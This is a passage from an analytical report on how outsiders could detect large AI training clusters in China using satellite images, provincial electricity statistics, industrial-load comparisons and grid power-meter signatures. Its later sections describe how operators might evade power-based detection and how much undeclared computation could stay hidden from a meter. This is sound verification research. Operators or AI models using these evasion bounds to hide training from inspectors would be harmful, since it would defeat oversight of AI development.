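Many of the projects are close together in the Chahar High-Tech Zone. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* reports more than thirty data centers there, belonging to various companies. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) describes cranes, stacks of steel rods and boulevards named after Apple and Huawei. According to a local report that Tan and colleagues cite, nearly 30,000 people were building 22 data-center projects in the zone in September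 2026. Anyone searching satellite images for cleared land, chillers and new substations would find all three within a few kilometres of each other.

Caixin Global gives the city's data services 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the first half of 2026, up 85.2% from a year earlier:

4,000,000 MWh ÷ 4,344 hours ≈ 920 MW

Colossus 2 has a total capacity of 1,324 MW. At the usual 60 to 80% of capacity, it would average about 790 to 1,060 MW. All of Ulanqab's data centers together therefore used roughly as much electricity as that one American site would.

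Tan and colleagues put announced projects across Inner Mongolia at 25 GW, more than all the data-center capacity now in China. Developers will probably build only part of this, and the plots they clear won't show which projects have customers.

### How big is Galaxy?

The Galaxy campus is an example of a site with several reported sizes. Its owner, Envision, opened the first phase in August 2026. The most detailed source is an environmental filing for its substation, Envision's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2025). The filing uses a different name for the campus, but the location fits. It places an Envision turbine factory just north of the substation, and Tan and colleagues saw Envision's blade factory across the road from Galaxy.

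| Figure | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 MW | IT power of the first phase | Tan and colleagues |
| 160 MW | Total electrical load of the first phase, due in 2026 | Envision's filing |
| 480 MW | Total load of two phases, due by 2027 | Envision's filing |
| 800 MW | Maximum IT power of the full campus of four phases, due by the end of 2027 | Tan and colleagues |
| 2 GW | Renewable power plants, or a distant plan for the campus | Press reports |

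The two figures for the first phase agree well, giving a peak PUE of 1.33 (160 divided by 120). At that ratio, 800 MW of IT power would need about 1,070 MW in total, more than twice what the filing describes. Envision may have enlarged its plans since December 2025, or the filing may cover only part of the campus.

The 2 GW figure is more confusing because sources disagree about what it measures. Envision (2026) announced a campus "designed to scale to over 2GW of capacity". News reports, including Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)*, took this as the size of the data center. But according to *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China* (Lu, 2026), a company spokesperson told Yicai that 2 GW of renewable generation would back the site. That makes sense for a campus of several hundred megawatts, since 2 GW of wind turbines running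 at 35% of capacity would produce 700 MW on average.

Some evidence supports the other reading. Envision also promises room for a million AI accelerators. If each needed as much power as an Ascend 910C, about 1,560 W, they would take 1.56 GW of IT power and roughly 2.1 GW in total. Envision may therefore mean both. An analyst should count 120 MW as built, treat 800 MW as a plan, and leave the 2 GW out of any total of computing capacity until there is construction to match it.

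The filing describes two outdoor 160 MVA transformers, with room for a third, so satellite images of the substation can be used to track the campus's growth. With one transformer out of service, the substation could still supply 152 MW if two are installed, or 304 MW if three are. Envision would need to build much more before the campus could reach its full 800 MW.

The dates are harder to reconcile. According to the filing, work on the first phase hadn't begun in December 2025, and the substation would take from March to September 2026 to build. Envision opened the campus on 6 August. Either it built 120 MW in under eight months, or the filing lagged behind construction. A free Sentinel-2 image from that winter could probably settle this by showing whether the site was bare ground or already had a roofed building.

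This filing gives exact coordinates, loads and a construction schedule, so others like it can partly replace the American permits that analysts are used to. But the filings vary in what they disclose, and Zhongyun Zhigu's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2026), for a data-center substation in Datong, Shanxi province, leaves the coordinates blank in the public version.

DeepSeek's plans in the same city show how heavily analysts depend on documents. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) traces the first hint to job advertisements for Ulanqab in April. Bloomberg later reported a site of about one gigawatt. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays that the site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028 and notes that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan. Data Center Map's *DeepSeek Ulanqab* gives no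 public location for it.

VNET's first two buildings in Ulanqab took 15 and 19 months from clearing to operation. If DeepSeek's first building takes as long and opens at the end of 2027, crews must have cleared the land between May and September 2026. The site may well already appear in satellite images, among the other new plots.

### What would make a training cluster stand out?

A feature is useful evidence only if training clusters have it much more often than ordinary data centers do. The calculation is:

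Updated odds = prior odds × (share of training clusters with the feature ÷ share of other sites with it)

Suppose 5 of 200 large sites hold frontier training clusters, so a random site has a 2.5% chance of holding one. If 90% of training clusters and 60% of the other sites have some feature, seeing it raises the chance to only 3.7%. Three independent features like that raise it to 8%. A single feature found at 90% of training clusters but only 3% of other sites would raise it to 43%. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has published how common the likely features are in China, though scattered evidence gives a rough idea.

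High power density, visible as closely packed cooling equipment, is the most useful sign. Cottier and Bye used power density to rule out one zone at Horinger. But dense cooling is common in Inner Mongolia, where 297,000 of the region's 315,000 petaflops (94%) are for AI. AI's share of buildings is lower, because one AI server does as much arithmetic as hundreds of ordinary ones. Dense cooling there mostly distinguishes AI from storage and ordinary cloud computing, but a building that answers users' requests can be just as dense as one that trains models.

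Having a single tenant is normal for a large new data-center building, because ordinary wholesale landlords also rent out entire buildings. GDS and VNET, two Chinese landlords listed in the United States, signed 1.3 GW of wholesale orders in the first half of 2026, according to Everlyn and colleagues. At 50 MW each, that would be 26 orders in six months. A single tenant would matter because a developer can only network a whole campus for one training run if it controls the campus, but a satellite image wouldn't show whether a building has one tenant.

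**Joined buildings** may indicate a training cluster if enclosed bridges or newly dug trenches connect the data halls, since training needs very fast links. Ordinary campuses also have shared pipes, power cables and covered walkways. Fibre is thin enough to share any of these routes, so a training cluster could look like a row of separate buildings. At Galaxy, Envision avoids the need to link buildings by putting the computing in one building of 120,000 square metres. Joined buildings are probably uncommon enough to be worth noting, but their absence is very weak evidence against a training cluster.

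**Unusual security** is a poor guide to whether a data center is used for frontier training. Fences, gatehouses and cameras are standard because customers such as banks insist on them. Military guards or air defences would be much rarer, but they would point to a military user, who might want the computers for something else. Official connections are also fairly common. Strider and SCSP found that at least 88 of 856 organisations involved in China's AI data centers, about 10%, had documented ties to the army, the defence industry or entities under American sanctions.

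Fast construction would stand out in the United States but not in China, where builders routinely deliver 100 MW in under a year, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Galaxy's first phase did so. Yicai's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* reports that Alibaba Cloud's modular design takes 100 days, compared with a standard 6 to 12 months. These times may leave out clearing the land or installing the servers, which would help explain why VNET's buildings seem slower. Either way, an analyst can't treat a ten-month build in China as a sign of a crash programme.

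A site outside the hubs can still fit national policy, so its location alone is not a reason for suspicion. The policy asks for only 60% of new capacity to be in the hubs, which leaves up to 40% that could be built elsewhere. Strider and SCSP identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers, with at least one in every region except Tibet.

Data centers in unexpected places can be ordinary. Datong, in Shanxi, is outside all eight national computing hubs. Volcano Cloud's *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2026) describes an additional 220 kV substation for a computing center there, with a 21.5 km connection to a planned 500 kV station. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* lists the Datong project under ByteDance, a commercial company expanding its network. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg used investment approvals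 and tender documents to find data centers planned for the Xinjiang desert, and confirmed a construction site near Yiwu. The Xinjiang sites deserved attention because the documents listed restricted Nvidia chips, which was much stronger evidence than their location in empty desert.

An analyst who found all six features at a site would still be unsure, partly because the features overlap. A new, very large AI campus is likely to be dense, built quickly and leased to one tenant, so counting each of these as independent evidence would overstate the evidence.

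### Who uses the computers, and for what

As in the United States, the owner's name often doesn't show who uses a data center. By Everlyn and colleagues' count, ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of the country's delivered data-center capacity, or nearly 5 GW, and rents almost all of it. The publicly listed landlords GDS and VNET won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders from 2024 onwards, so most of these buildings belong to companies that disclose less. State-owned China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 GW of AI data centers, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that China's technology companies rely on state-backed data centers as much as their own, which may help explain why the largest American companies spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure.

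In a leased data center, the landlord chooses the roof, the chillers and the substation, and they look the same whoever rents the racks. Epoch AI can therefore only guess who uses VNET's campus. Analysts need a lease, a filing, a job advertisement or a supplier who will talk to do better than guess.

Distinguishing training from inference is harder still, because the same chips can do both. A company can train a model for three months and then use the cluster to serve customers without changing the outside of the building. Power use during inference may fall at night, when users are less active, but a single satellite image can't show a daily cycle.

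A data center's location may not show whether it is used for training or inference. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin that training is moving west for cheap energy, while inference moves east to be near users. Ulanqab doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it is close enough to serve users in Beijing, 350 km away. Light in optical fibre makes the round trip in about 3.5 milliseconds, and the actual delay is about 4, far less than a chatbot takes to write one sentence. The city also promotes itself as the "capital of tokens", the units of text that models produce for users, and Envision advertises Galaxy's capacity to generate them.

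Demand for inference is also large enough to fill such sites. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* cites official figures for China's daily token use of about 100 billion in early 2024 and 140 trillion in March 2026, a 1,400-fold increase. A new campus with tens of thousands of AI chips could easily exist only to keep up with this growth.

### Chinese computing outside China

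Imagery of China also doesn't show the computing that Chinese companies use abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect overseas leasing by China's largest cloud and internet companies to double between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 GW. That implies roughly 2 GW now, or about 8% of the capacity inside China.

Its share of computing could be much larger, because foreign data-center owners can often install better chips. If a quarter of the 2 GW held Nvidia B200s or B300s, that quarter would provide about 590,000 H100e, seven times the estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. The 4 GW forecast also excludes the hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent directly from Western cloud providers.

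The Chinese government's 2023 plan called for computing facilities in countries that take part in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. But only two of the 207 AI data centers that Strider and SCSP found were outside China, one in Jakarta and one in Pasig in the Philippines. Their search covered sites with a Chinese owner, so it would have missed any that a Chinese company only rents.

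Satellites can photograph a leased campus in Malaysia as easily as one in Inner Mongolia, and the local utility may disclose more, but it is hard to tell whether a Chinese company uses the campus. A developer that rents chips by the hour from an American cloud provider doesn't need its own data center, and only the provider's customer records would show who was training a model.

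## Looking for gigawatt loads in China's electricity statistics

Chinese officials count nearly all the electricity the country uses, so a data center's consumption should be included in their totals even if its landlord keeps the tenants' names private. A one-gigawatt load running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. An analyst might hope to notice a load that large in official figures without buying satellite images.

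A gigawatt site running at the usual 60 to 80% of capacity would use 5.3 to 7.0 TWh a year. The calculations below assume the full 8.76 TWh, which makes the site look easier to find than it would be.

### What China publishes, and when

The National Energy Administration publishes national electricity consumption every month, about three weeks after the month ends. Its 23 November release, *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), puts October consumption at 870.9 TWh, up 1.6% from a year earlier. 中国信息报 (2026), the newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics, gives 10,368.2 TWh for all of 2025, up 5.0%.

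The monthly release also has figures for some sectors, including "internet data services", which is the closest thing to a monthly figure for data centers. The last column of the table converts each increase into the constant load that would produce it.

| January–October 2026 | Consumption (TWh) | Growth | Increase (TWh) | Equivalent constant load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National total | 8,944.2 | 3.7% | 319 | 43.7 GW |
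| Industry | 5,637.2 | 4.1% | 222 | 30.4 GW |
| High-tech and equipment manufacturing (part of industry) | 1,072.9 | 8.5% | 84 | 11.5 GW |
| Electric-vehicle charging and battery swapping | 150.0 | 55.9% | 54 | 7.4 GW |
| Internet data services | 89.2 | 40.8% | 26 | 3.5 GW |
| Households | 1,342.7 | −0.8% | −11 | −1.5 GW |

Provincial totals come from provincial bureaus and the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association. Breakdowns by industry can take more than a year to reach the statistical yearbooks, though some figures appear in the press first. 丁 reports in *2025年全社会用电量超10万亿千瓦时,意味着什么?* that electronics manufacturers in Jiangsu used more than 50 TWh for the first time in 2025.

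Figures for individual users are much harder to get. China's Statistics Law forbids anyone to release survey data that could identify a single respondent, a rule that the National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025) repeats for the people who run its surveys. If a county has only one large data center, its officials have a legal reason to withhold the data-center total.

Energy inspectors work site by site. Shanghai's industry regulator ordered inspections that cover computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 MW (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). Its notice refers to annexes that list the facilities. Such a list would help an analyst find data centers but not measure their electricity loads.

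### How far to trust the figures

Economists have often trusted Chinese electricity figures more than GDP figures. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that GDP numbers were "man-made" and that he preferred electricity, rail freight and bank lending. Electricity has the advantage of being metered and billed. Still, executives told the New York Times in 2012 that local officials were pressing plant managers to understate a slump.

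Ordinary revisions to China's electricity statistics are large enough to hide a gigawatt site, even if nobody falsifies the data. The National Energy Administration first put 2024 consumption at 9,852 TWh. A 2025 total of 10,368.2 TWh and growth of 5.0% imply that the 2024 figure was later revised to about 9,875 TWh. The difference of around 22 TWh equals the annual consumption of 2.5 one-gigawatt sites.

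Differences in definition create even larger gaps between figures. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts China's net demand in 2025 at just over 9,500 TWh. That is nearly 870 TWh below the official total, a difference equivalent to 99 gigawatts running all year, probably because the Chinese total includes power plants' own electricity use and line losses.

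The breakdown of electricity use by type of user is less reliable than the total, because a company couldn't easily hide its consumption from the grid company's meters but could misdescribe what the electricity was for. The fine for submitting false statistics is at most 500,000 yuan in serious cases, according to the law as Beijing's statistics bureau quotes it. At 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the price in Hohhot, a gigawatt site's electricity costs that much in less than an hour and a half.

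Honest misclassification is probably more common. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2026) explains that statisticians frequently put data centers into broad commercial or communications categories, and that some data centers share a meter with other users. In China, several agencies oversee data centers and often leave grid companies out of early planning. The grid company typically gets involved only when a site needs its connection, and then relies on the demand the owner declares.

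### At what level a gigawatt becomes visible

The table compares 8.76 TWh with totals of different sizes. The Inner Mongolia figure is approximate, and the industrial city is an illustration.

| Total | TWh a year | A gigawatt site's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China, 2025 | 10,368 | 0.08% |
| Growth in China's consumption, 2025 | 494 | 1.8% |
| Inner Mongolia | about 500 | 1.8% |
| Internet data services, at October 2026's rate | 117 | 7.5% |
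| Jiangsu's electronics manufacturers, 2025 | just over 50 | 17% |
| An industrial city (assumed) | 50 | 18% |
| Ulanqab's data services, at the rate of early 2026 | 8 | 109% |

A one-gigawatt load is too small to detect in China's national consumption total. Running continuously through October, it would use 0.74 TWh, or 0.09% of the previous October's consumption, which is less than the smallest step in the published growth rate.

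Weather alone can change China's monthly electricity use by ten times as much as a one-gigawatt load would. Households used about 7.4 TWh less in October 2026 than in October 2025, when a heatwave kept air conditioners running in eastern and central China. That is equivalent to switching off 9.9 GW for the month.

Looking for consumption above the forecast doesn't help find a gigawatt load, because the forecast can be off by much more than a gigawatt. In July, the China Electricity Council, which knows the Chinese power system better than almost any outsider, predicted growth of 5 to 6% for 2026, according to Zhitong Finance's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* (2026). If growth stays at 3.7%, that forecast will have missed by 15 to 27 GW.

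The figure for internet data services is much more sensitive to a single large site. The sector averaged 13.3 GW in October, about 3.4 GW more than a year earlier, so a new gigawatt site would account for nearly 30% of a year's growth. But at that rate the sector adds a gigawatt every three and a half months even without an exceptionally large site. An analyst would have to know how much ordinary data centers added before attributing the rest to one campus.

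Seasonal changes in cooling also complicate this. *互联网数据服务业用电同比增超四成，AI热潮正转化为真实电力需求* (朱, 2026) gives 9.05 TWh for May and 40.28 TWh for the first five months. Subtracting these from the later totals shows that the sector averaged 13.3 GW from June to September, the same as in October. Operators were almost certainly still adding servers, but their cooling equipment needs less power in autumn. Comparing the same month in two years removes most of this effect but requires waiting a year.

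Whether a new load is detectable in provincial or city data depends on its size relative to the usual unexplained variation in demand. Inner Mongolia's 500 TWh a year is an average of 57 GW. If an analyst can predict each month's demand to within 2%, the typical error is 1.1 GW, and a gigawatt site can't be distinguished from it. The assumed industrial city averages 5.7 GW, so even a 5% error is only 285 MW, and a gigawatt load would be unmistakable if it arrived all at once.

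A gigawatt of load seldom appears all at once, because operators open large campuses in phases. A phase like Galaxy's first, at 160 MW, would be smaller than the usual error in that city. The analyst might not recognise the whole gigawatt for a year or two, and by then the buildings would have been visible from above for even longer.

### Industrial loads that resemble a cluster

Once an analyst has found a jump in steady demand, the next job is to work out what caused it. Aluminium smelters are the closest match to a large cluster. They make the metal by passing a current through a bath at about 960 °C, and if the power fails for more than a few hours, the contents of the cells can solidify. Operators therefore run a smelter day and night at nearly constant power. A modern one uses about 13,500 kWh per tonne:

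8,760,000 MWh ÷ 13.5 MWh per tonne ≈ 649,000 tonnes a year

If a province's electricity consumption rose by 0.73 TWh a month and stayed at that level, an analyst couldn't tell from the total alone whether the cause was a single large new smelter or a gigawatt of AI chips.

The smelter would leave other evidence. The province's aluminium output would rise by about 54,000 tonnes a month. The smelter would need around 3,400 tonnes of alumina, its raw material, every day, or roughly a trainload. Satellite images would show the long parallel halls that house its cells, without rows of chillers. Statisticians count smelters under industry and data centers under services, so a breakdown by sector should separate them if both have reported correctly.

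A province's electricity use can jump even without any construction. In Yunnan, which depends on hydropower, smelters have cut output in dry seasons and restarted when the rain returned. Restarting 650,000 tonnes of annual capacity would add a gigawatt of load within weeks. China also caps its national aluminium capacity at about 45 million tonnes, so a new smelter often replaces one elsewhere. A matching fall in another province's electricity use would be good evidence that a smelter had moved.

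Other heavy industries can produce a similar load. The electricity figures below are typical values.

| Product | Electricity per tonne | Annual output that needs a constant gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polysilicon, for solar panels | 55,000 kWh | 160,000 tonnes |
| Aluminium | 13,500 kWh | 650,000 tonnes |
| Silicomanganese, a ferroalloy used in steelmaking | 4,000 kWh | 2.2 million tonnes |
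| Calcium carbide, a raw material for plastics | 3,200 kWh | 2.7 million tonnes |

Electric cars don't charge at a constant rate, but a monthly total doesn't show how use varies over the day. 环球网's *我国年用电量突破10万亿度 在全球单一国家中尚属首次* puts an electric car's consumption at 15 kWh per 100 km. At that rate, a car driven 15,000 km a year uses 2,250 kWh, and about 3.9 million such cars use as much electricity as a gigawatt site. Electric and plug-in hybrid cars made up 64.3% of new car sales in October, according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026), so growth of that size is routine.

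Ferroalloys were a major industry in Ulanqab long before data centers were. The city's furnaces make several million tonnes of ferroalloys a year, and it also has carbide and graphite plants. Making five million tonnes at 4,000 kWh per tonne would take 20 TWh a year, or about 2.3 GW on average. The city's data services drew about 424 MW more on average in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Making another 930,000 tonnes of silicomanganese a year would have raised the city's total load by the same amount.

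A weak steel market could just as easily offset growth in computing's electricity use. China's four most energy-intensive industries used 0.8% less electricity in October than a year earlier, according to Wu Liqiang of the China Electricity Council (周, 2026, *10月居民生活用电量同比下降6.4%*). An analyst studying Ulanqab needs the separate figure for data services, because total electricity use could stay flat while a large campus was opening.

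### Why estimates of data-center consumption differ

Estimates of how much electricity China's data centers use differ. Several of the older ones come from *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025).

| Estimate | Recent consumption | Forecast for 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China Daily report on the State Council's website, 2021 | 200 TWh in 2020 | 400 TWh |
| Later government figures | 77 TWh in 2022; 150–200 TWh in 2025 | 400 TWh |
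| Goldman Sachs, early 2025 | 200 TWh | Almost 600 TWh |
| IEA, 2025 | About 100 TWh in 2024 | About 280 TWh |
| Economic Daily, June 2026 | 130 TWh in 2022; 196 TWh in 2025 | Over 700 TWh |
| National Energy Administration, July 2026 | 1.6% of demand, or about 166 TWh | 800 TWh |

*Energy demand from AI* projects an increase of 175 TWh, or 170%, from 2024, which gives the IEA's 2030 figure. The next estimate is from Economic Daily's *数据中心建设强化“算电协同”* (2026). The National Energy Administration's forecast is from China News Service's *算力用电剧增 中国求解“算电”难题* (2026).

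Data centers can't have used 200 TWh in 2020 and 77 TWh in 2022, so these estimates must cover different things. The two figures for 2022, 77 and 130 TWh, may differ because one source counted only the computing equipment and the other counted the whole facility. Economic Daily attributes 45 to 60% of a data center's consumption to computing equipment, and 77 TWh is 59% of 130 TWh. Neither source explains its method, however.

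The monthly figure for internet data services is lower than any of the estimates for 2025. It implies about 63 TWh for January to October 2025, and about 78 TWh for the year if November and December matched October. Economic Daily's figure is two and a half times as large. The monthly figure probably leaves out many server rooms owned by telecommunications carriers, banks, factories and government offices, since statisticians may count these under their owners' main business. They could count an AI campus under either internet data services or its owner's main business.

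The IEA also seems to use a narrower definition than Economic Daily. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centers worldwide at 485 TWh in 2025, and Ye reports the IEA's estimate that China had 25% of the global total in 2024. At the same share, China would have used about 121 TWh in 2025. A Chinese total of 196 TWh would be 40% of the IEA's world total, which is hard to believe given how much larger American capacity is.

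Estimates based on buildings can't settle the question either. If the 24 GW that Everlyn and colleagues count is total facility power, the sites use 126 to 168 TWh a year at 60 to 80% of capacity. If it is IT power and the PUE is 1.4, they use 177 to 235 TWh. Together, the two ranges cover most recent estimates. Wang and colleagues add that operators under cost or regulatory pressure may understate their consumption, and that server utilisation can range from under 10% to nearly 100%.

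These differences are larger in forecasts. The National Energy Administration's forecast for 2030 is nearly three times the IEA's, partly because it is more recent. In 2025 the IEA thought data centers might account for 6% of China's demand growth up to 2027. Internet data services, even on the narrow official definition, accounted for 8% of growth in the first ten months of 2026, so the IEA's forecast now looks too low.

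Wu also said the sector accounted for 18.9% of October's growth, but that share is a poor guide to the trend. The sector's increase that month was ordinary, and its share was high because a fall in household demand made the national increase unusually small.

### Does building so much power capacity point to an AI programme?

China had 4,160 GW of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, up 10.9% in a year, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is an increase of about 409 GW. Everlyn and colleagues report that the grid companies spent 24% more than they originally planned for 2021–2025, and that the plan for 2026–2030 adds another 40%, bringing it to more than 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion). This growth does not by itself show that China is preparing for an enormous AI effort.

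One test of that reading is how much China's electricity demand would grow without AI. The IEA expects demand to grow by an average of 520 TWh a year until 2030, and the National Energy Administration expects computing to add more than 100 TWh a year. Subtracting 100 TWh leaves about 420 TWh, slightly less than the 450 TWh a year that China added over the past decade. Using the IEA's lower estimate of data centers' share leaves about 490 TWh. China would therefore be building power plants at about its present pace even without AI.

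Growth in wind and solar could also explain the grid spending. They made up about three-quarters of the increase in capacity, and they need long lines from the windy, sunny north and west to the coastal cities. Grid spending sped up in 2024, when both AI and renewables were growing quickly, so we can't separate the two causes by timing alone.

The system also doesn't look short of power. The average plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Part of the fall comes from the growing share of solar and wind farms, which run for fewer full-power hours than coal plants. But capacity grew about three times as fast as consumption, which would be odd if a surge in computing were the main reason for building it.

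AI explains some of the expansion, as the government openly acknowledges. China News Service reports that the coordination of computing and electricity appeared in the annual government work report for the first time in 2026 and is also in the new five-year plan. If the National Energy Administration's forecast is right, computing will account for over a fifth of growth in electricity demand up to 2030. Even then, rising investment would be evidence of a large AI industry but wouldn't show that any particular cluster exists.

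The same inference is much stronger in the United States, where the IEA expects demand to grow by only about 84 TWh a year, with data centers accounting for half of that growth. A gigawatt site equals about a tenth of a year's growth there, compared with less than 2% in China. If an American utility suddenly plans several new gas plants after years of flat demand, it probably has data centers as customers, whereas similar plans in a Chinese province may reflect ordinary growth in demand.

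A lack of new power plants would be no more informative. A gigawatt cluster running for ten months needs 7.3 TWh, which China's existing plants could supply by each running for less than two extra hours over that period. The local grid may still need reinforcing, but China would not have to expand its national generating capacity to power one secret cluster.

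## What measurements on the grid itself can show

A gigawatt cluster barely changes China's monthly electricity totals, but the engineers who run its substation would almost certainly notice it, because they had to plan the connection and their instruments record the power flowing through it. Finer measurements are more useful for the harder tasks of working out what a known data center is doing and finding sites too small to stand out. What these measurements show depends on how often the meter takes a reading.

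| Interval between readings | What the readings can show | Who usually has them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A month | Average load | Any utility, from its bills |
| 15 minutes to an hour | How flat the demand is | Utilities with smart meters |
| A few seconds | Large loads switching on and off | Utility control rooms |
| Half a second or less | The rhythm of training | Few utilities, though many modern substation devices could record it |

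About 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). These meters sample voltage and current thousands of times a second but store only the energy used in each interval, usually 15 minutes for a business, so they measure the regular rise and fall in power during AI training but don't keep a record of it.

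### Flat demand

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, because it uses much less power at night. AI chips on a long training run work around the clock, so their load factor is close to 1.

Parshall examined 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW and found only six with a median monthly load factor above 0.9. If that share held for all of the roughly 492,000 American buildings of this size, inspectors would have about 3,700 buildings with demand this flat to check. The real number could be quite different, since most of the sample were university and public buildings. Smelters also have flat demand, so this test can only narrow the search.

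### The rhythm of training

Training has a more distinctive pattern of power use, because in each step the chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with calculation taking 55 to 80% of the time and power falling by about 30% for the rest.

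The swing is large because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. If 10,000 chips cut their draw at the same moment, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. If they rose and fell independently, most of the changes would cancel out and the total swing would be only about 100 times that of one chip.

Grid operators worry about these swings because a load that pulses at one of the grid's natural frequencies can set off large oscillations. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, has raised this concern.

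Ko and Zhu simulated seven one-gigawatt data centers on a model of the western North American grid. The frequency at some generators swung by up to 0.2 hertz (cycles per second), and swings that occurred about once per second closely followed those in the data centers' demand. An instrument far from a data center could therefore, in principle, detect swings in its demand.

The simulation probably exaggerates how easy that would be. The model grid already had an unstable oscillation at 1.06 Hz near the data centers. When Ko and Zhu replaced seven generators with renewable plants, that instability disappeared and the swings shrank, even though the data centers hadn't changed. An observer would therefore need a good model of the grid to convert the size of a distant oscillation into megawatts.

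### Telling training from other work

A meter on the data center's own supply would get a much clearer signal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether such a meter could tell training from inference. They had no power recordings from a large data center, so they simulated them. They used Ko and Zhu's model for training but let the rhythm drift, because hot chips and congested network links slow real runs for seconds to hours. They built their own model for inference, in which power fluctuates without a steady rhythm. Both simulations included eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs running in the background.

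The test has three steps:

1. Cut five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, and calculate how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz.
2. Find the strongest line that runs through all the pieces, with a penalty each time it jumps to another frequency.
3. Report training if the line is stronger than in 99% of the simulated recordings of inference.

The test detected every training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% of runs at the largest drift. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift, but 23% at moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

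A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per period would produce about three alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence over a day, which reduces false alarms to roughly one site in a thousand. In their small-scale experiments, operators who tried to evade detection needed 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result, and the day-long test still caught at least 87% of their runs.

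These are good results, but the test's frequency range may be too narrow. The slowest rhythm it covers repeats every 3.3 seconds. Parshall used recordings of three real jobs on 8 or 16 chips, whose steps took 10 to 16 seconds. Scher and Thiergart's estimate for Llama 3.1, one exchange every 6.2 seconds, is also too slow for the test, although there may be faster swings within each step. Kimpson and colleagues could extend the range to lower frequencies by analysing longer pieces, but they would have to measure the detection rate again.

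The test also detects any steady rhythm, regardless of its cause. Running a model over a large batch of documents could produce one, and so can a chip's own power controls. Some data centers smooth their load to protect the grid, which would weaken the signal at the main meter and might require another meter closer to the chips.

### How much computation a power meter can miss

Detecting that a site is training doesn't show how much computation it has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared work could go undetected even with a perfect power meter. The same amount of energy could support very different amounts of computation, because the energy used per operation varies. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, they measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending mainly on the number format.

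The hidden work has to fit within two limits:

- Energy limit = uncertainty in the energy use of the declared work and idle equipment ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation
- Capacity limit = (1 − share of capacity in declared use) × speed of the hidden work relative to the declared work

As an operator declares more work, the energy limit on hidden work loosens and the capacity limit tightens. The worst case for an inspector is when declared work takes up 42% of the machine. If the hidden work runs twice as fast, the capacity limit is then (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16, so the inspector can't use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the machine could do in the declared format.

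That is a cautious upper bound, because a real machine may not be able to reach every unfavourable value at once. Kimpson and colleagues still constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41%. With the fullest set of extra checks, including re-running the declared work under the observed conditions, the bound falls to 5.9%. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would still equal 5,900 chips working full time. The calculation assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter can't confirm.

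Power readings are much better at showing that training is happening than at measuring how much computation it uses. An inspector enforcing a limit on computation would also have to check the computing work itself.

### Finding small sites by comparing meters

A developer could also split a training run among many small sites, at some cost in efficiency. Parshall studied whether an American utility could find sites with only 16 H100s each. That is the largest cluster that a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would leave unregistered. With its servers each chip draws about 1 kW, and cooling adds about 60%:

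16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

This is about as much as 20 American households use, so the site would stand out on a residential meter. On a commercial meter of its own, its flat demand would give it away. If it bypassed the meter, the utility could look for it with an energy balance:

Unmetered load = power entering a line − sum of the customers' meters − losses in wires and transformers

Suppose 4,000 kW enters a neighbourhood's line, the customers' meters add up to 3,850 kW, and engineers expect losses of 120 kW. The remaining 30 kW could be a hidden site, or the true losses could be 150 kW and there is no site. Looking for sudden changes in the remainder avoids most of this problem, because a steady error in the loss estimate doesn't produce a jump. But a site already running when monitoring begins won't show up until it stops or restarts.

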